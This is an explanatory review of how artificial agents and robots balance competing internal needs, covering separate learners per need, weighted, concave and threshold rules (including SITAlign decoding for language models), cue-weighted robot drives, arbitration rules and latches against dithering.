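In the experiments so far, one learner handles all of an agent's needs. It adds up an action's effects on every need and learns a single estimate of the result. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) tried a different design in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. Yoshida and colleagues describe it as independent sub-agents that each learn to meet one need and compete when the agent chooses an action. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the results suggest that this design is more efficient in complex environments.

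One likely advantage of using a separate learner for each need is that each learner has a smaller problem. With four needs at ten levels each, a single learner faces 10,000 combinations, while four learners face ten levels each, or 40 in all. A neural network can generalise across combinations without visiting each one, but it still has to learn which inputs matter for which reward. A learner responsible only for charging does not have to learn that the robot's temperature is irrelevant to the position of the charger.

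Separate learners may also explore more without added random moves. Suppose a robot has found its charger but not the bay where it can cool down. Once the battery is full, the charging learner's estimates are low for every move, so the cooling learner's estimates decide where the robot goes. Those estimates are still poor, so they lead the robot to places where the charging learner would never have sent it. This wandering stops as the cooling learner improves. A single learner has only one set of estimates, and if these favour the area around the charger early on, the robot may stay there unless its designer forces it to try other actions.

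The separation should also help when the environment changes. If the hospital moves the charger, the charging learner has to revise its estimates, but the cooling learner can keep its own. In a single learner, the old position of the charger affects the estimates for every combination of needs.

#### What separate learners cost

Using separate learners causes difficulties because they have to share one body. Suppose a robot can make only one stop. A fast charger is worth 10 to the charging learner and 0 to the cooling learner. A cooling bay is worth 0 to the charging learner and 10 to the cooling learner. A third bay has a slow charger and a fan, and is worth 6 to each.

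If the learner with the highest estimate decides alone, the robot goes to the fast charger or the cooling bay, for a total of 10. It misses the third bay, which is worth 12 in total, because neither learner rates it highest.

Adding up the learners' estimates solves this problem but can create another. Suppose the robot may also wait one step, and each learner has a discount factor of 0.9. If each learner's estimates assume that it will choose the next stop, it values waiting at 9, the discounted value of getting its favourite stop one step later. The total for waiting is 18, which counts both favourite stops even though the robot can go to only one of them in the next step. The robot therefore waits, and because the sums are the same at the next step, it waits again.

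This error arises with Q-learning, a common method in which a learner values an action by assuming it will choose the best action for itself afterwards. If each learner instead estimates what follows from the actions the robot actually takes, it stops favouring waiting, because the robot gains nothing by it. However, each learner's estimates then depend on the other learners' behaviour and have to change whenever that behaviour does.

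Splitting the reward can also lose information. If the drive is a sum of squared needs, it splits into one part per need, and the reward for a unit of charge does not depend on the robot's temperature. The drive function with n = 4 and m = 2 does not split this way, because thirst makes food less rewarding. A food learner that cannot observe thirst would therefore get different rewards in situations it cannot tell apart. Its designer can let it observe thirst, which makes its learning problem larger again, or switch to a drive that splits, which removes the interaction between needs.

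### Three ways to combine needs

Whether an agent has one learner or several, its designer has to decide how far the agent may neglect one need to satisfy another. Suppose a robot scores its satisfaction on each of two needs from 0 to 10, and can choose between the outcomes (10, 1) and (5, 5). If it maximizes the sum of the scores, it chooses the first outcome, which totals 11 rather than 10, and neglects its second need almost completely.

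Another option is to apply a concave function to each score before adding, so that each further unit of satisfaction counts for less than the one before. With square roots, (10, 1) scores 3.16 + 1 = 4.16 and (5, 5) scores 2.24 + 2.24, about 4.47, so (5, 5) now ranks higher.

The designer can also set a minimum for the second need and let the robot choose the best outcome that meets it. A minimum of 4 excludes (10, 1), no matter how high the first score is. The table adds two outcomes just on either side of the minimum.

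| Rule | (10, 1) | (10, 3.9) | (10, 4.1) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.19 | 4.47 |
| At least 4 on the second need, then highest sum | excluded | excluded | 14.1 | 10 |

The scores in the first two rows barely change between 3.9 and 4.1, and those two rules rank the unequal outcome above (5, 5) at each value. The threshold rule ranks (5, 5) higher at 3.9, giving up five units of the first need to gain 1.1 units of the second, but at 4.1 it gives up none.

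Every rule that picks one outcome has to switch from one to another at some point. As the second score in the unequal outcome rises from 1, the square-root rule switches from (5, 5) to that outcome at about 1.7. The two outcomes are equally good by the rule's measure at that point, so a small mistake there makes almost no difference by that measure. The threshold rule, by contrast, switches where the difference in the sums is large.

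#### What weights can and cannot do

A designer who dislikes the first row of the table might give the second need more weight. If it counts double, (10, 1) scores 12 and (5, 5) scores 15. But if the robot can also reach (1, 10), that outcome scores 21, and the robot will neglect the first need instead of the second.

No choice of weights makes a weighted sum select the balanced outcome, (5, 5), over both (10, 1) and (1, 10). If the first need has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of w, (5, 5) beats (10, 1) only when w is above 1.25, and beats (1, 10) only when w is below 0.8. Adding the square roots of the two values with equal weights does select (5, 5).

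Weighted sums remain common because they are simple to compute and to learn from. Shan and colleagues reward their navigation agents with a weighted sum of a bonus for signal strength and penalties for collisions, for entering areas without satellite positioning and for the motivational signal. They argue that adding a bounded cost keeps learning stable, whereas multiplying the reward by urgency might not. In an earlier model described by Laurencon and colleagues, Konidaris and Barto varied the weights over time to prioritize resources that were hard to reach. This makes a weighted sum more responsive, but the weights are still fixed at any one moment, and the same limitation remains.

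#### Drives as concave rules

Homeostatic agents usually have a concave rule because their drive grows faster than their need. Suppose the set point for both scores is 10. Then (10, 1) leaves needs of 0 and 9, and (5, 5) leaves needs of 5 and 5. If the drive is the sum of the squared needs, it is 81 for (10, 1) and 50 for (5, 5), so the agent prefers (5, 5). If the drive were the plain sum of the needs, it would be 9 and 10, and the agent would prefer (10, 1).

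In the grid environment of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the coupled drive combines a concave rule with a weight by adding an agent's squared need to half its partner's squared need. Suppose an agent with food has a need of 0.2, its partner has a need of 0.5, and one piece of food reduces either need by 0.1. Eating lowers the owner's squared need from 0.04 to 0.01, a gain of 0.03. Passing the food lowers the partner's squared need from 0.25 to 0.16, which counts as a gain of 0.045 after halving, so the owner should share if we ignore the walk. If the partner's need is only 0.3, passing gains 0.025 and the owner should eat. The owner favours itself because its partner's need counts half, but it still shares with a partner that is much worse off because the needs are squared.

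The result also depends on whether the concave function applies to each moment or to a total over time. Suppose one robot gets (10, 0) one day and (0, 10) the next, while another gets (5, 5) on both days. Their totals are the same, so a rule that takes square roots of the totals scores them equally. A rule that takes square roots each day and adds them gives 6.3 to the alternating robot and 8.9 to the balanced one. The daily rule makes more sense for a need such as charge, because a full battery on Tuesday doesn't make up for an empty one on Monday. Keeping discounted drive small works like the daily rule, because the drive at every step counts.

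#### When no option meets the minimum

A minimum suits needs that have a real threshold, such as the energy a bird needs to survive a cold night. A concave function only approximates such a need, and may let a robot drain its battery for a large enough gain on another drive.

A designer who uses a threshold rule must also decide what the agent does when every option fails. If a robot can reach only (10, 3.9) and (9, 3), a minimum of 4 excludes both. The robot could take the option closest to the minimum, stop and call for help, or drop the less important of several minimums. Weighted and concave sums don't need such a fallback because they can rank any set of options, even if all of them are bad.

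### Thresholds in language models

Designers of language models face the same choice, because they want responses to be helpful, harmless, truthful and brief. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a threshold rule based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. The method, SITAlign, maximises one main criterion, such as helpfulness, and requires the others to meet minimum scores.

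To choose a minimum harmlessness score, the researchers generated responses with a small open model and scored them with a separate reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. They then asked GPT-4 which responses were harmless. It judged about 90% of those that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, and the researchers concluded that −12 was a good enough threshold. By the same measure, up to about 10% of the responses that meet the threshold are harmful, so meeting it does not guarantee that a response is safe.

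SITAlign works while the model is writing and doesn't change the model itself. For each token (a word or part of a word), it takes ten candidates and estimates how the finished response would score on every criterion if it continued with each one. It then raises the probability of the candidates that do well. A multiplier sets how much each secondary criterion counts. In principle, the multiplier is zero when the candidates already exceed that criterion's threshold on average, and grows as they fall short. SITAlign thus uses a weighted sum at every step, but recomputes the weights to meet the thresholds. It approximates the weights to save time, so it may not meet the thresholds exactly.

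SITAlign also applies the threshold to the expected score over the possible next tokens, rather than to each token's score. Suppose two candidate tokens lead to responses that score (10, 1) and (5, 5) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the minimum for harmlessness is 4. A model that picks the second token three-quarters of the time has an average harmlessness of 4, so it meets the threshold even though a quarter of its responses score 1 for harmlessness.

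Averaging removes the abrupt flip in the earlier table. If the unequal response scores 3.9 on harmlessness, the model has to choose the balanced one only 9% of the time to bring the average up to 4. If it scores 4.1, the model never has to choose the balanced one. Setting a threshold on the average score of a choice that involves chance is therefore a form of graded control. A designer who wants to exclude every response below the threshold needs a stricter rule, which brings back the abrupt flip.

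#### What the tests found

The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which maximises a weighted combination of the criteria. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those of a baseline model. With helpfulness as the main criterion and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than MOD's. When the threshold was on humour instead, the advantage was about 10%. MOD scored higher on the criteria that SITAlign only held to a threshold.

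One example shows what extra helpfulness can mean. A user asks which tools are needed to dismember a body. MOD refuses and asks the user not to promote violence. SITAlign also declines, but recommends a funeral director for questions about lawful ways to dispose of human remains.

These results fit the idea that a model can stop improving on a secondary criterion once its performance on that criterion is good enough. They do not show that thresholds are better than weights in general, because the two methods produced different compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness. MOD with less weight on harmlessness might have been as helpful as SITAlign. When the researchers raised the minimum for harmlessness in other tests, the responses became less helpful. A threshold therefore sets a compromise just as a weight does, though it may be easier for a designer to choose.

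#### Objectives that should not be traded

In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) raise a more basic objection to weights. In a weighted sum, enough of one good always makes up for a lack of another, and they argue that this is sometimes illegitimate. For example, a response that reveals private data is not acceptable just because it is very helpful. On their view, privacy, safety, legality and honesty can act as constraints that an action must satisfy before the system compares it with others on helpfulness or style. Which of these act as constraints depends on the context.

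They support this with a short proof. If each of two actions gets the same scores in one context as in another, a weighted sum that uses only the scores must rank the actions the same way in both contexts. But if a constraint applies in only one context, the correct ranking may differ between them, and the weighted sum then gets at least one ranking wrong. For example, a hospital's assistant might give "send the test result" the same scores for helpfulness and privacy risk whether or not the patient has consented, even though it should send the result if the patient has consented and withhold it otherwise.

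The proof is sound, but it doesn't support choosing thresholds over weights. A concave sum or a minimum score would fail in the same way, since any rule that uses only the scores has to treat identical scores identically. The example lacks information about consent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can be adequate once the system represents whatever determines which constraints apply. Their case for constraints rests on the moral claim that some losses cannot be made up for. Someone who accepts that claim has a reason to prefer a minimum even over a concave rule, which still allows such a loss if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

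They also address cases where every option fails. They include asking a question, refusing, requesting confirmation and passing the decision to a person among the system's possible actions, so it usually has at least one acceptable option. For example, the assistant that is unsure about consent can ask for it.

Zhou and colleagues set out conditions under which designers can justify keeping a single score. The score should rank actions much as human or institutional judges do, and the action with the highest score should rarely violate a constraint. Both conditions should still hold under stress tests, such as adversarial requests. To decide whether to use the single score, the designer sets thresholds in advance for how much disagreement, how many violations and how much deterioration under stress to tolerate.

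## How robots choose between competing drives

A designer can train an agent to trade one need against another, or write a rule that compares its drives several times a second as it moves. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used a rule of this kind in a simple robot built from a Nao, a small humanoid. It walks around an arena two metres square, where red balls count as food and green balls as drink.

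The robot has two internal variables, energy and hydration, which run from 0 to 100 and have a set point of 100. Its need for each is the shortfall from that set point. Both needs grow by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot "dies" if either need reaches 100. If both needs start at 20 and the robot finds no food or water, it lasts 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Each bite or sip reduces the matching need by 10. The energy variable is simulated, and Lewis and Cañamero recharged the robot's actual battery between runs.

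### One control cycle

Parts of the program run in parallel at different rates, but each choice depends on the same steps:

1. The robot updates its internal variables. Suppose that energy is at 50 and hydration at 60.
2. It subtracts each variable from its set point, which gives a need of 50 for food and 40 for drink.
3. It looks for balls in its camera image and measures the largest one of each colour. This size is the cue. It grows as the robot gets closer and is zero if no ball of that colour is in view.
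4. It combines each need with its cue to get a score for hunger and a score for thirst.
5. It sorts its behaviours by score and starts the highest one, provided that the score is above an activation threshold and the motors it needs are free.

The last step repeats eight times a second. If hunger wins, the robot chooses in the same way between the smaller behaviours that serve hunger, such as eating, wandering and walking towards a ball. The choice is winner-take-all only between behaviours that need the same motors, so a lower-scoring behaviour that uses different motors can still run at the same time.

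### How a cue can outweigh a larger need

The formula in the fourth step is

motivation = need + need × α × cue

The first term is the drive and the second is the incentive. α sets the weight given to cues. Suppose the robot in the example can see a drink ball, with a cue of 1, but no food.

| α | Hunger score (need 50, no food in view) | Thirst score (need 40, drink in view) | Robot seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
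| 0.1 | 50 | 44 | food |
| 0.35 | 50 | 54 | drink |
| 0.6 | 50 | 64 | drink |

With α at 0.35, the robot goes for the drink although it needs food more. It chooses the drink whenever its thirst is more than 74% of its hunger, because 1/1.35 is about 0.74.

The formula multiplies the cue by the need, so a ball does not attract a robot whose need is zero. If the formula added the two instead, a delivery robot might stop at free chargers even with a full battery.

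The cue also affects how long the robot keeps eating. Suppose it is at a food ball with a cue of 1, its thirst is 50 and no drink is in view. With α at 0.35, it eats until its hunger falls to about 37, well after thirst became the larger need. With α at 0.1, it stops at about 45. Lewis and Cañamero call this continued eating "persistence", and they use "opportunism" for turning aside to a resource the robot needs less. Raising a fixed α increases both.

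### Three arbitration rules

*Assessing the Performance of Different Behavior Selection Architectures* (Ho, Avila-Garcia and Nehaniv, 2005) compared winner-take-all with two other rules in a simulated world. The agents had four internal variables (energy, moisture, glucose and body temperature) and died if any of them left its viable range. They could rest in a cave, drink from a lake or river, eat mushrooms on a mountain, and warm up in a desert or cool down elsewhere. Apples provided both moisture and glucose, but grew only in an oasis in summer. The river froze in winter. The agents had no memory and searched at random.

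An agent with a static threshold consumes a resource only if it finds one while the matching variable is below a fixed value. It then stays at the resource until the variable reaches its upper limit, even after the variable rises above the threshold.

A winner-take-all agent uses Lewis and Cañamero's formula with α fixed at 1. It recalculates every motivation at each time step and acts on the highest one.

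A voting agent starts from the same motivations but uses them to score each behaviour. It multiplies each motivation by the rate at which the behaviour would meet that need, then adds the results. The score for eating an apple therefore includes both thirst and hunger. This lets the agent find compromises that winner-take-all misses, such as the bay with a slow charger and a fan in the earlier example.

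#### What the comparison found

Ho and colleagues ran each rule ten times in each of four settings, which differed in how nourishing the apples were. They measured lifespan, overall comfort (the average level of the internal variables) and physiological balance, which is higher when those variables vary less.

| Rule | Lifespan | Overall comfort | Physiological balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static threshold | about the same as winner-take-all | high | worst |
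| Winner-take-all | about the same as static threshold | lowest | best |
| Voting | close to the others in one setting, shorter in three | about the same as static threshold | in between |

Graded control did not keep these agents alive longer than a threshold did. The differences in comfort and balance come from when an agent stops consuming. The threshold agent consumes until it is full, so its variables are higher on average but swing more widely. The winner-take-all agent stops as soon as another motivation overtakes the current one. Ho and colleagues say this creates dynamic thresholds, like the switching point that moved with the delivery robot's parcel queue.

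The threshold agents also had a rule that kept them at a resource until they were full, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading. The ranking may also depend on the world, which is why Cañamero, Avila-Garcia and Hafner tested four architectures in several worlds in *First experiments relating behavior selection architectures to environmental complexity*.

#### Why voting depended on the apples

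The voting agents' behaviour changed sharply with the nutritional value of apples. A short calculation that leaves out the cues shows why. Suppose water meets thirst and mushrooms meet hunger, each at a rate of 1, while apples meet both at a rate of r. If the larger motivation is a and the smaller is b, the best single-purpose behaviour scores a, and eating an apple scores r(a + b). Eating an apple therefore scores higher when b/a is greater than (1 − r)/r.

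| Apple's rate, r | The apple wins when the smaller motivation is | What Ho and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | never larger enough (a tie at best) | the agent ignored apples |
| 4/7 | more than 75% of the larger | it consumed apples, mushrooms and water |
| 2/3 | more than 50% of the larger | roughly the same behaviour as at 1/2 |
| 1 | any size above zero | it sought only apples |

The result reported for 2/3 is odd, because the formula favours apples more at that rate than at 4/7. It may be an error for "the same as at 1", though the cues could also have contributed.

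At a rate of 1, the voting agent ignored water and mushrooms even when it came across them. At 4/7 it took whatever it found, and its lifespan rose significantly, almost to that of agents using the other two rules. Winner-take-all agents lived about as long in every setting because their rule does not use the rates. A designer who chooses voting therefore has to get the rates right, and these can change once the robot is in use. A worn charger, for example, may deliver less current than the designer assumed.

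Under both winner-take-all and voting, but not the static threshold, agents in the river or lake tended to stay there and keep drinking even when they could have moved on to the desert, because the surrounding water kept the cue strong. Ho and colleagues proposed turning off the cue's contribution in certain situations. Winner-take-all robots can also have the opposite problem of switching too often, known as dithering. In *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, Girard, Cuzin and Guillot (2003) reduced dithering with a rule based on part of the vertebrate brain.

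### Keeping drives comparable

Winner-take-all and voting both compare drives for different needs, so the choice of units matters here too. One solution is to let the designer choose a suitable drive function for each need. *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a physical robot. Its energy drive follows a power function, and its drive to protect its motors follows a hyperbolic tangent, which climbs quickly and then levels off below a fixed maximum. The designer balances the needs through these curves, without knowing in advance what the robot will encounter.

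However, the right balance may depend on those surroundings. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, designed a framework that keeps drives on a comparable scale and adjusts their priorities during the robot's life. *Creatures Learn Action Selection in a Multi-Motivational System* (2006), a student project based on the framework, explains that each drive has a satiation level and a priority parameter. The parameter selects the curve that determines how much reward the robot gets from the drive at each level of satiation.

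A designer can change a drive's priority without changing its scale by using a family of curves. Let s be the satiation level, from 0 (completely unmet) to 1 (fully met), and let the drive be 1 − sᵏ, where a larger k means a higher priority. Suppose a delivery robot is at 70% charge. Its drive to charge is 0.30 when k is 1 and 0.66 when k is 3. With k at 3, the robot behaves at 70% charge as it would at 34% with k at 1. The drive is 0 with a full battery and 1 with an empty one, whatever the value of k. If the designer doubled the drive instead, it would reach 2 with an empty battery and could overrule any other drive, however urgent.

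According to *Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, Konidaris and Barto's framework gives a drive higher priority when its resource is scarce. For example, a robot would start looking for a charger earlier in a hospital where other robots often occupy the chargers. The framework produces a reward for each drive, so it can also supply the rewards for a learning agent with several objectives.

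The student project tested the idea with two simulated species, strong "spiders" and fast "ants", each with a drive to reproduce and a drive to destroy the other species. With fixed priorities, the spiders eventually wiped out the ants. When the priorities could change, the ants came to favour reproduction and the two species coexisted. The spiders unexpectedly gave less priority to destroying ants. This is only weak evidence for the original framework, because it comes from a single simulation and the student devised the updating rules.

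*Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* (2008) combined adaptive priorities with a model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that Girard and colleagues also modelled. In a minimal survival task, the robot behaved more economically when resources allowed, without reducing its chances of survival. Its earlier adaptation also strongly affected how it chose between a plentiful resource and a scarce one. Two robots with the same program, needs and view of their surroundings can therefore choose differently if they have adapted to different environments.

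### Adding a planner

The robots described so far choose between behaviours that take effect almost at once, but a delivery robot also needs a route. Stoytchev and Arkin's *Combining Deliberation, Reactivity, and Motivation* (2001) describes a wheeled robot that fetched faxes in an office building, using drives combined with a planner and a reactive controller.

When a person requests a fax on a map of the floor, the planner finds a path to the fax room and turns it into a list of waypoints and a finite-state controller for following them. The reactive controller then drives the robot by combining the movements that simple behaviours produce, such as heading for a waypoint or avoiding an obstacle. The robot can therefore steer partly around someone while still making progress, although the choice to go home is all or nothing.

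Four motivational variables, each between 0 and 1, influence what the robot does:

- Curiosity rises steadily with time and makes the robot respond to sounds, such as someone clapping. Each response lowers it, so the robot stops responding to a sound that goes on for long.
- Frustration rises when the robot repeatedly fails at a task, and otherwise falls with time.
- Homesickness rises with time and sends the robot back to its charging station.
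- Anger falls with time, but rises if someone keeps making noises after the robot has stopped responding. At a high enough value, the robot tells the person to stop.

None of these variables is a need in the sense used here, because none is computed from a set point.

The robot has no arms, so it must ask someone to put the fax on top of it. In one recorded run, nobody was there. The robot's frustration and anger variables jumped after about 110 seconds, which triggered the planner to send it to wait in the corridor. When nobody came there either, its homesickness variable began to rise faster than usual at about 170 seconds, and the robot gave up and went home. The variables changed gradually, but they changed the plan only when they crossed a threshold that triggered the planner.

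Stoytchev and Arkin report that seven of ten runs succeeded. The other three failed because the robot estimated its position from its own movements, and the errors built up. People helped the robot in only four runs, and in three it abandoned the delivery and went home, so the seven successes apparently include three in which nobody got a fax. Going home may well be right when no help is available, but a user would not count it as a successful delivery.

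They did not test the same robot without drives, but name this comparison as a question for future work. They also leave open when a robot should ignore a person to attend to its own goals.

### When internal state changes what a cue is worth

In the designs above, a need affects which act the robot chooses. Internal state can also change how much value the robot gives to the same resource. Lewis and Cañamero tested this with a variable they call a pleasure hormone, which controls α, the weight on cues.

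The hormone has a background level of 10, which gives an α of 0.1. When the robot starts to satisfy a need, the program releases more. A bite of food adds about 16 units, which raises α to 0.26, and half of the extra disappears every 3.3 seconds. If a robot with a thirst of 40 sees a drink with a cue of 1, the drink scores 44 when the robot has consumed nothing recently and 50.4 just after a bite of food.

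Lewis and Cañamero compared this robot with versions that had a fixed α. They ran each version ten times in each of two arenas, for up to six minutes per run. The easy arena had four food balls and four drink balls in plain view. In the harder one, a box blocked the view and the food and drink were in separate areas.

The main measure is discomfort, which is 100 minus the geometric mean of energy and hydration (the square root of their product). The geometric mean gives extra weight to the more urgent need. With levels of 90 and 10, it is 30, so discomfort is 70, whereas an ordinary average would put discomfort at 50. A dead robot scores 100 for the rest of the run.

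| α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths in ten runs, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

In the easy arena, no robot died and the highest α worked best. In the hard arena, robots with the lowest α left each resource too early to build up a reserve for the next search, and nearly all of them died. The highest α gave the lowest discomfort but led to four deaths, compared with two for the middle value. Lewis and Cañamero attribute the extra deaths to robots working on their smaller need while the larger one approached the fatal limit. With ten runs each, though, the difference could easily be chance.

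The hormone did not improve survival over a well-chosen fixed value. Its advantage is that it partly separates persistence from opportunism, because it keeps α high while the robot is consuming something and lets it fall during a search. The robot was therefore about as persistent as one with α fixed at 0.35, but no more easily distracted than one with α fixed at 0.1. Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone's settings, so a tuned version might do better.

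#### Pleasure that serves no need

In a third experiment, eating or drinking released extra hormone, regardless of how much it reduced a need. The arena had six food balls and only two drink balls. Four of ten robots died without the extra hormone, three when eating released it, and one when drinking released it. Average discomfort was 57.6, 52.2 and 50.1 respectively.

Extra pleasure from the plentiful food reduced the robot's discomfort, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. They explain that the robot ate for longer, so its thirst was further ahead of its hunger by the time it found a drink. It then drank for longer too, and ended up with more food and drink. They acknowledge the risk that, through the same mechanism, a robot could find something very pleasurable that does little for its needs.

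Their robot does not learn, so the hormone affects only its present choices. Cos and colleagues trained simulated agents whose reward depended on their internal state. They found that the form of this dependence strongly influenced how well the agents adapted and how stable their internal variables were. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) also used reinforcement learning. Their agent represents a mobile robot and has both drives based on Hull's theory and preferences for certain actions.

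Nobody appears to have repeated Ho and colleagues' comparison, Stoytchev and Arkin's delivery test or Lewis and Cañamero's experiments on current robots. Shan and colleagues' 2026 navigation agents exist only in simulation and have a single motivational signal, so they are no substitute. Better cameras and navigation would probably prevent some of the failures, such as the fax robot's position errors, but α would still affect when a robot leaves one resource for another, because that effect follows from the formula.

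This effect can be hard to see by watching a robot. Lewis and Cañamero describe two idealised robots that an observer could not tell apart by their movements alone. Both spend the same time searching and consume the same amounts of food and drink, but one gets extra pleasure from the scarce resource and keeps its needs well below the fatal limit, while the other comes close to that limit on every cycle.

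## When an agent should keep to its choice and when it should switch

An agent that always serves its largest need can spend nearly all its time travelling. Suppose a simulated agent needs food and water, which are 200 steps apart. Each need grows by 0.1 per step, and each step of eating or drinking lowers the matching need by a net 1. The agent is standing at the food, with a need of 50.5 for food and 50 for water.

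1. It eats for one step. Its need for food falls to 49.5 and its need for water rises to 50.1.
2. Water is now the larger need, so it walks to the water. Both needs grow by 20 on the way, so the gap between them is still only 0.6 when it arrives.
3. It drinks for one step. Its need for water falls from 70.1 to 69.1, while its need for food rises to 69.6.
4. Food is now the larger need, so it walks back, and arrives with needs of 89.6 and 89.1.

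The agent is dithering: it has spent 2 of 402 steps eating or drinking, and both needs have grown by about 39. It leaves each resource as soon as the other need is slightly larger, however large both needs are. It would have to stay at each resource for about 45 steps just to keep its needs from growing.

Giving cues a larger fixed weight, as in Lewis and Cañamero's robot, reduces dithering but also makes the agent easier to distract. Designers can instead increase the agent's persistence directly.

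### Latches

The usual remedy is a latch, which Bryson (2008) describes in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* as two thresholds and a single bit of memory. The drive starts controlling behavior at one threshold and stops at the other. Between the two, the bit records whether the drive is already in control. Roborock's mowers follow a rule of this kind, returning to the charger at 15% battery and restarting at 85%.

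A latch makes behaviour depend on history. Suppose someone lifts a mower off its charger at 50% and puts it down next to another mower that has been working and is also at 50%. If both follow the two-threshold rule to the letter, the mower that was charging heads back to the charger and the other keeps mowing. They have the same program, battery level and surroundings, and differ only in the remembered bit. (This matters for predicting an agent, since its needs alone no longer determine what it does.)

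The mower may be right to return to its charger at 50%, but at 84% it would cross the lawn to gain one more percentage point. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, give the example of a simulated monkey whose grooming partner walks off. With an ordinary latch, which they call a strict latch, the monkey might spend five minutes pursuing a new partner for the last five seconds of grooming. They propose a flexible latch that lets the agent reconsider after an interruption.

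The agents have an energy level for each behaviour. This level falls with time and rises when the agent performs that behaviour. The level has three thresholds: δ (the lowest), ψ and φ (the highest).

| Mechanism | Drive takes charge | Drive lets go if nothing interrupts | Drive lets go after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latch | below δ | at δ | at δ |
| Strict latch | below δ | at φ | at φ |
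| Flexible latch | below δ | at φ | anywhere above ψ |

Suppose δ is 200, ψ is 225 and φ is 300, and an agent's food runs out when its level has reached 260. An agent without a latch would have left at 200. An agent with a strict latch looks for another food source to gain the last 40 units. An agent with a flexible latch treats its hunger as satisfied and turns to something else. If the food had run out at 210, the agent with the flexible latch would also have looked for more.

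### What latches changed in simulation

Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested the three mechanisms on agents that could eat, drink, groom each other and explore. Eating and drinking shared the highest priority. An agent groomed only when neither was pressing, and explored when it had nothing else to do. Grooming and exploring represent an artificial agent's actual job, such as making tea in an office, which it can do only if it manages its upkeep efficiently.

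Each trial had five agents and ran for 5,000 steps, with 15 trials per condition. The agents lost 0.1 units of each energy level per step and gained 1.1 for each step of eating or drinking. They started at δ, which was 200, so they could go 2,000 steps without food before they died. The researchers counted useful acts, such as eating, but not the steps spent finding food and walking to it. The table gives the average per agent when nothing interrupted them. The size of the latch is φ minus δ.

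| Latch size | Eating | Drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no latch) | 443 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 452 | 452 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 478 | 479 | 454 | 1,414 |
| 100 | 494 | 498 | 468 | 2,037 |

A latch mainly reduces the number of trips an agent makes between resources. Agents without a latch spent more than 4,000 steps on these trips and never groomed or explored. They ate almost as much as agents with one, because every agent loses 500 units in 5,000 steps and needs about 455 steps of eating to replace them.

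The latch also has to be large enough. A reserve of 10 units lasts 100 steps, but the longest trip in this world takes 212, so an agent with a latch that small may be hungry again before it reaches the water.

#### Interruptions

In the next experiments, the researchers interrupted the agents a fixed number of times during each behaviour. After each interruption, an agent could not stay where it was and had to consider another source. The latch size was 100. The flexible latch had ψ equal to δ, so an agent above δ reconsidered its priorities at every interruption.

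| Interruptions | Useful acts, strict latch | Useful acts, flexible latch | Exploring, strict latch | Exploring, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 | 0 | 1,222 |

With five interruptions, an agent with the strict latch did barely better than an agent with no latch had done in the undisturbed world, because of the extra trips. If each interruption forces one more trip of 212 steps, five interruptions add 1,060 steps to a meal. In that time the agent's water level falls by 106 units, more than its full reserve of 100, so it is thirsty again by the time it finishes eating.

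Rohlfshagen and Bryson also tried placing ψ a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from δ to φ. With five interruptions, useful acts fell from 2,666 to 2,592, 2,318 and 1,923. They concluded that the middle threshold is usually unnecessary, and that an agent can reconsider at every interruption instead. They point out that this may not hold for smaller latches or more frequent interruptions. The high value of δ probably helped too, since an agent that leaves its food early still has at least 2,000 steps to find more.

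In a second, less controlled world, resources lay at random places, ran out as agents used them and reappeared elsewhere. A full source there holds 50 units, loses 2 per step to a feeding agent and regains 1, so it lasts a lone agent about 50 steps. An agent with a latch of 100 therefore can't fill up at one source and always faces an interruption. With this latch, agents explored for 1,289 steps if it was flexible and 689 if it was strict. With a latch of 10, which one source can easily fill, flexibility made no significant difference. (The caption to these results sets ψ equal to φ, which would make the two latches identical, so it is presumably a slip for δ.)

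#### Deaths

In the experiments so far, no agent died. Rohlfshagen and Bryson then lowered δ to 40 and φ to 45, so that agents could starve, and reported these figures in a row labelled "dead":

| Interruptions | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 601 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,551 | 861 |
| 3 | 4,551 | 1,143 |

The figures have no stated unit. They are most likely the average number of steps, out of 5,000, for which an agent was dead. They cannot be numbers of agents, because five agents in 15 trials make only 75. A figure of 4,551 would then mean that agents lived for about 449 steps, which is plausible because an agent that starts at 40 and finds no food lasts 400 steps. On this reading, agents with two interruptions per behaviour were alive for about 9% of the trial under the strict latch and 83% under the flexible one.

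An agent with the flexible latch reconsiders only when something outside interrupts it, so it may go on eating while its water runs out. The researchers therefore let eating and drinking interrupt each other when either level fell to 20, roughly the energy needed for the longest trip. The flexible latch's figure then fell from 861 to 417 with two interruptions and from 1,143 to 472 with three, but rose from 0 to 60 with one. The evidence for the two improvements is fairly weak (p < 0.05, where the researchers otherwise required p < 0.005).

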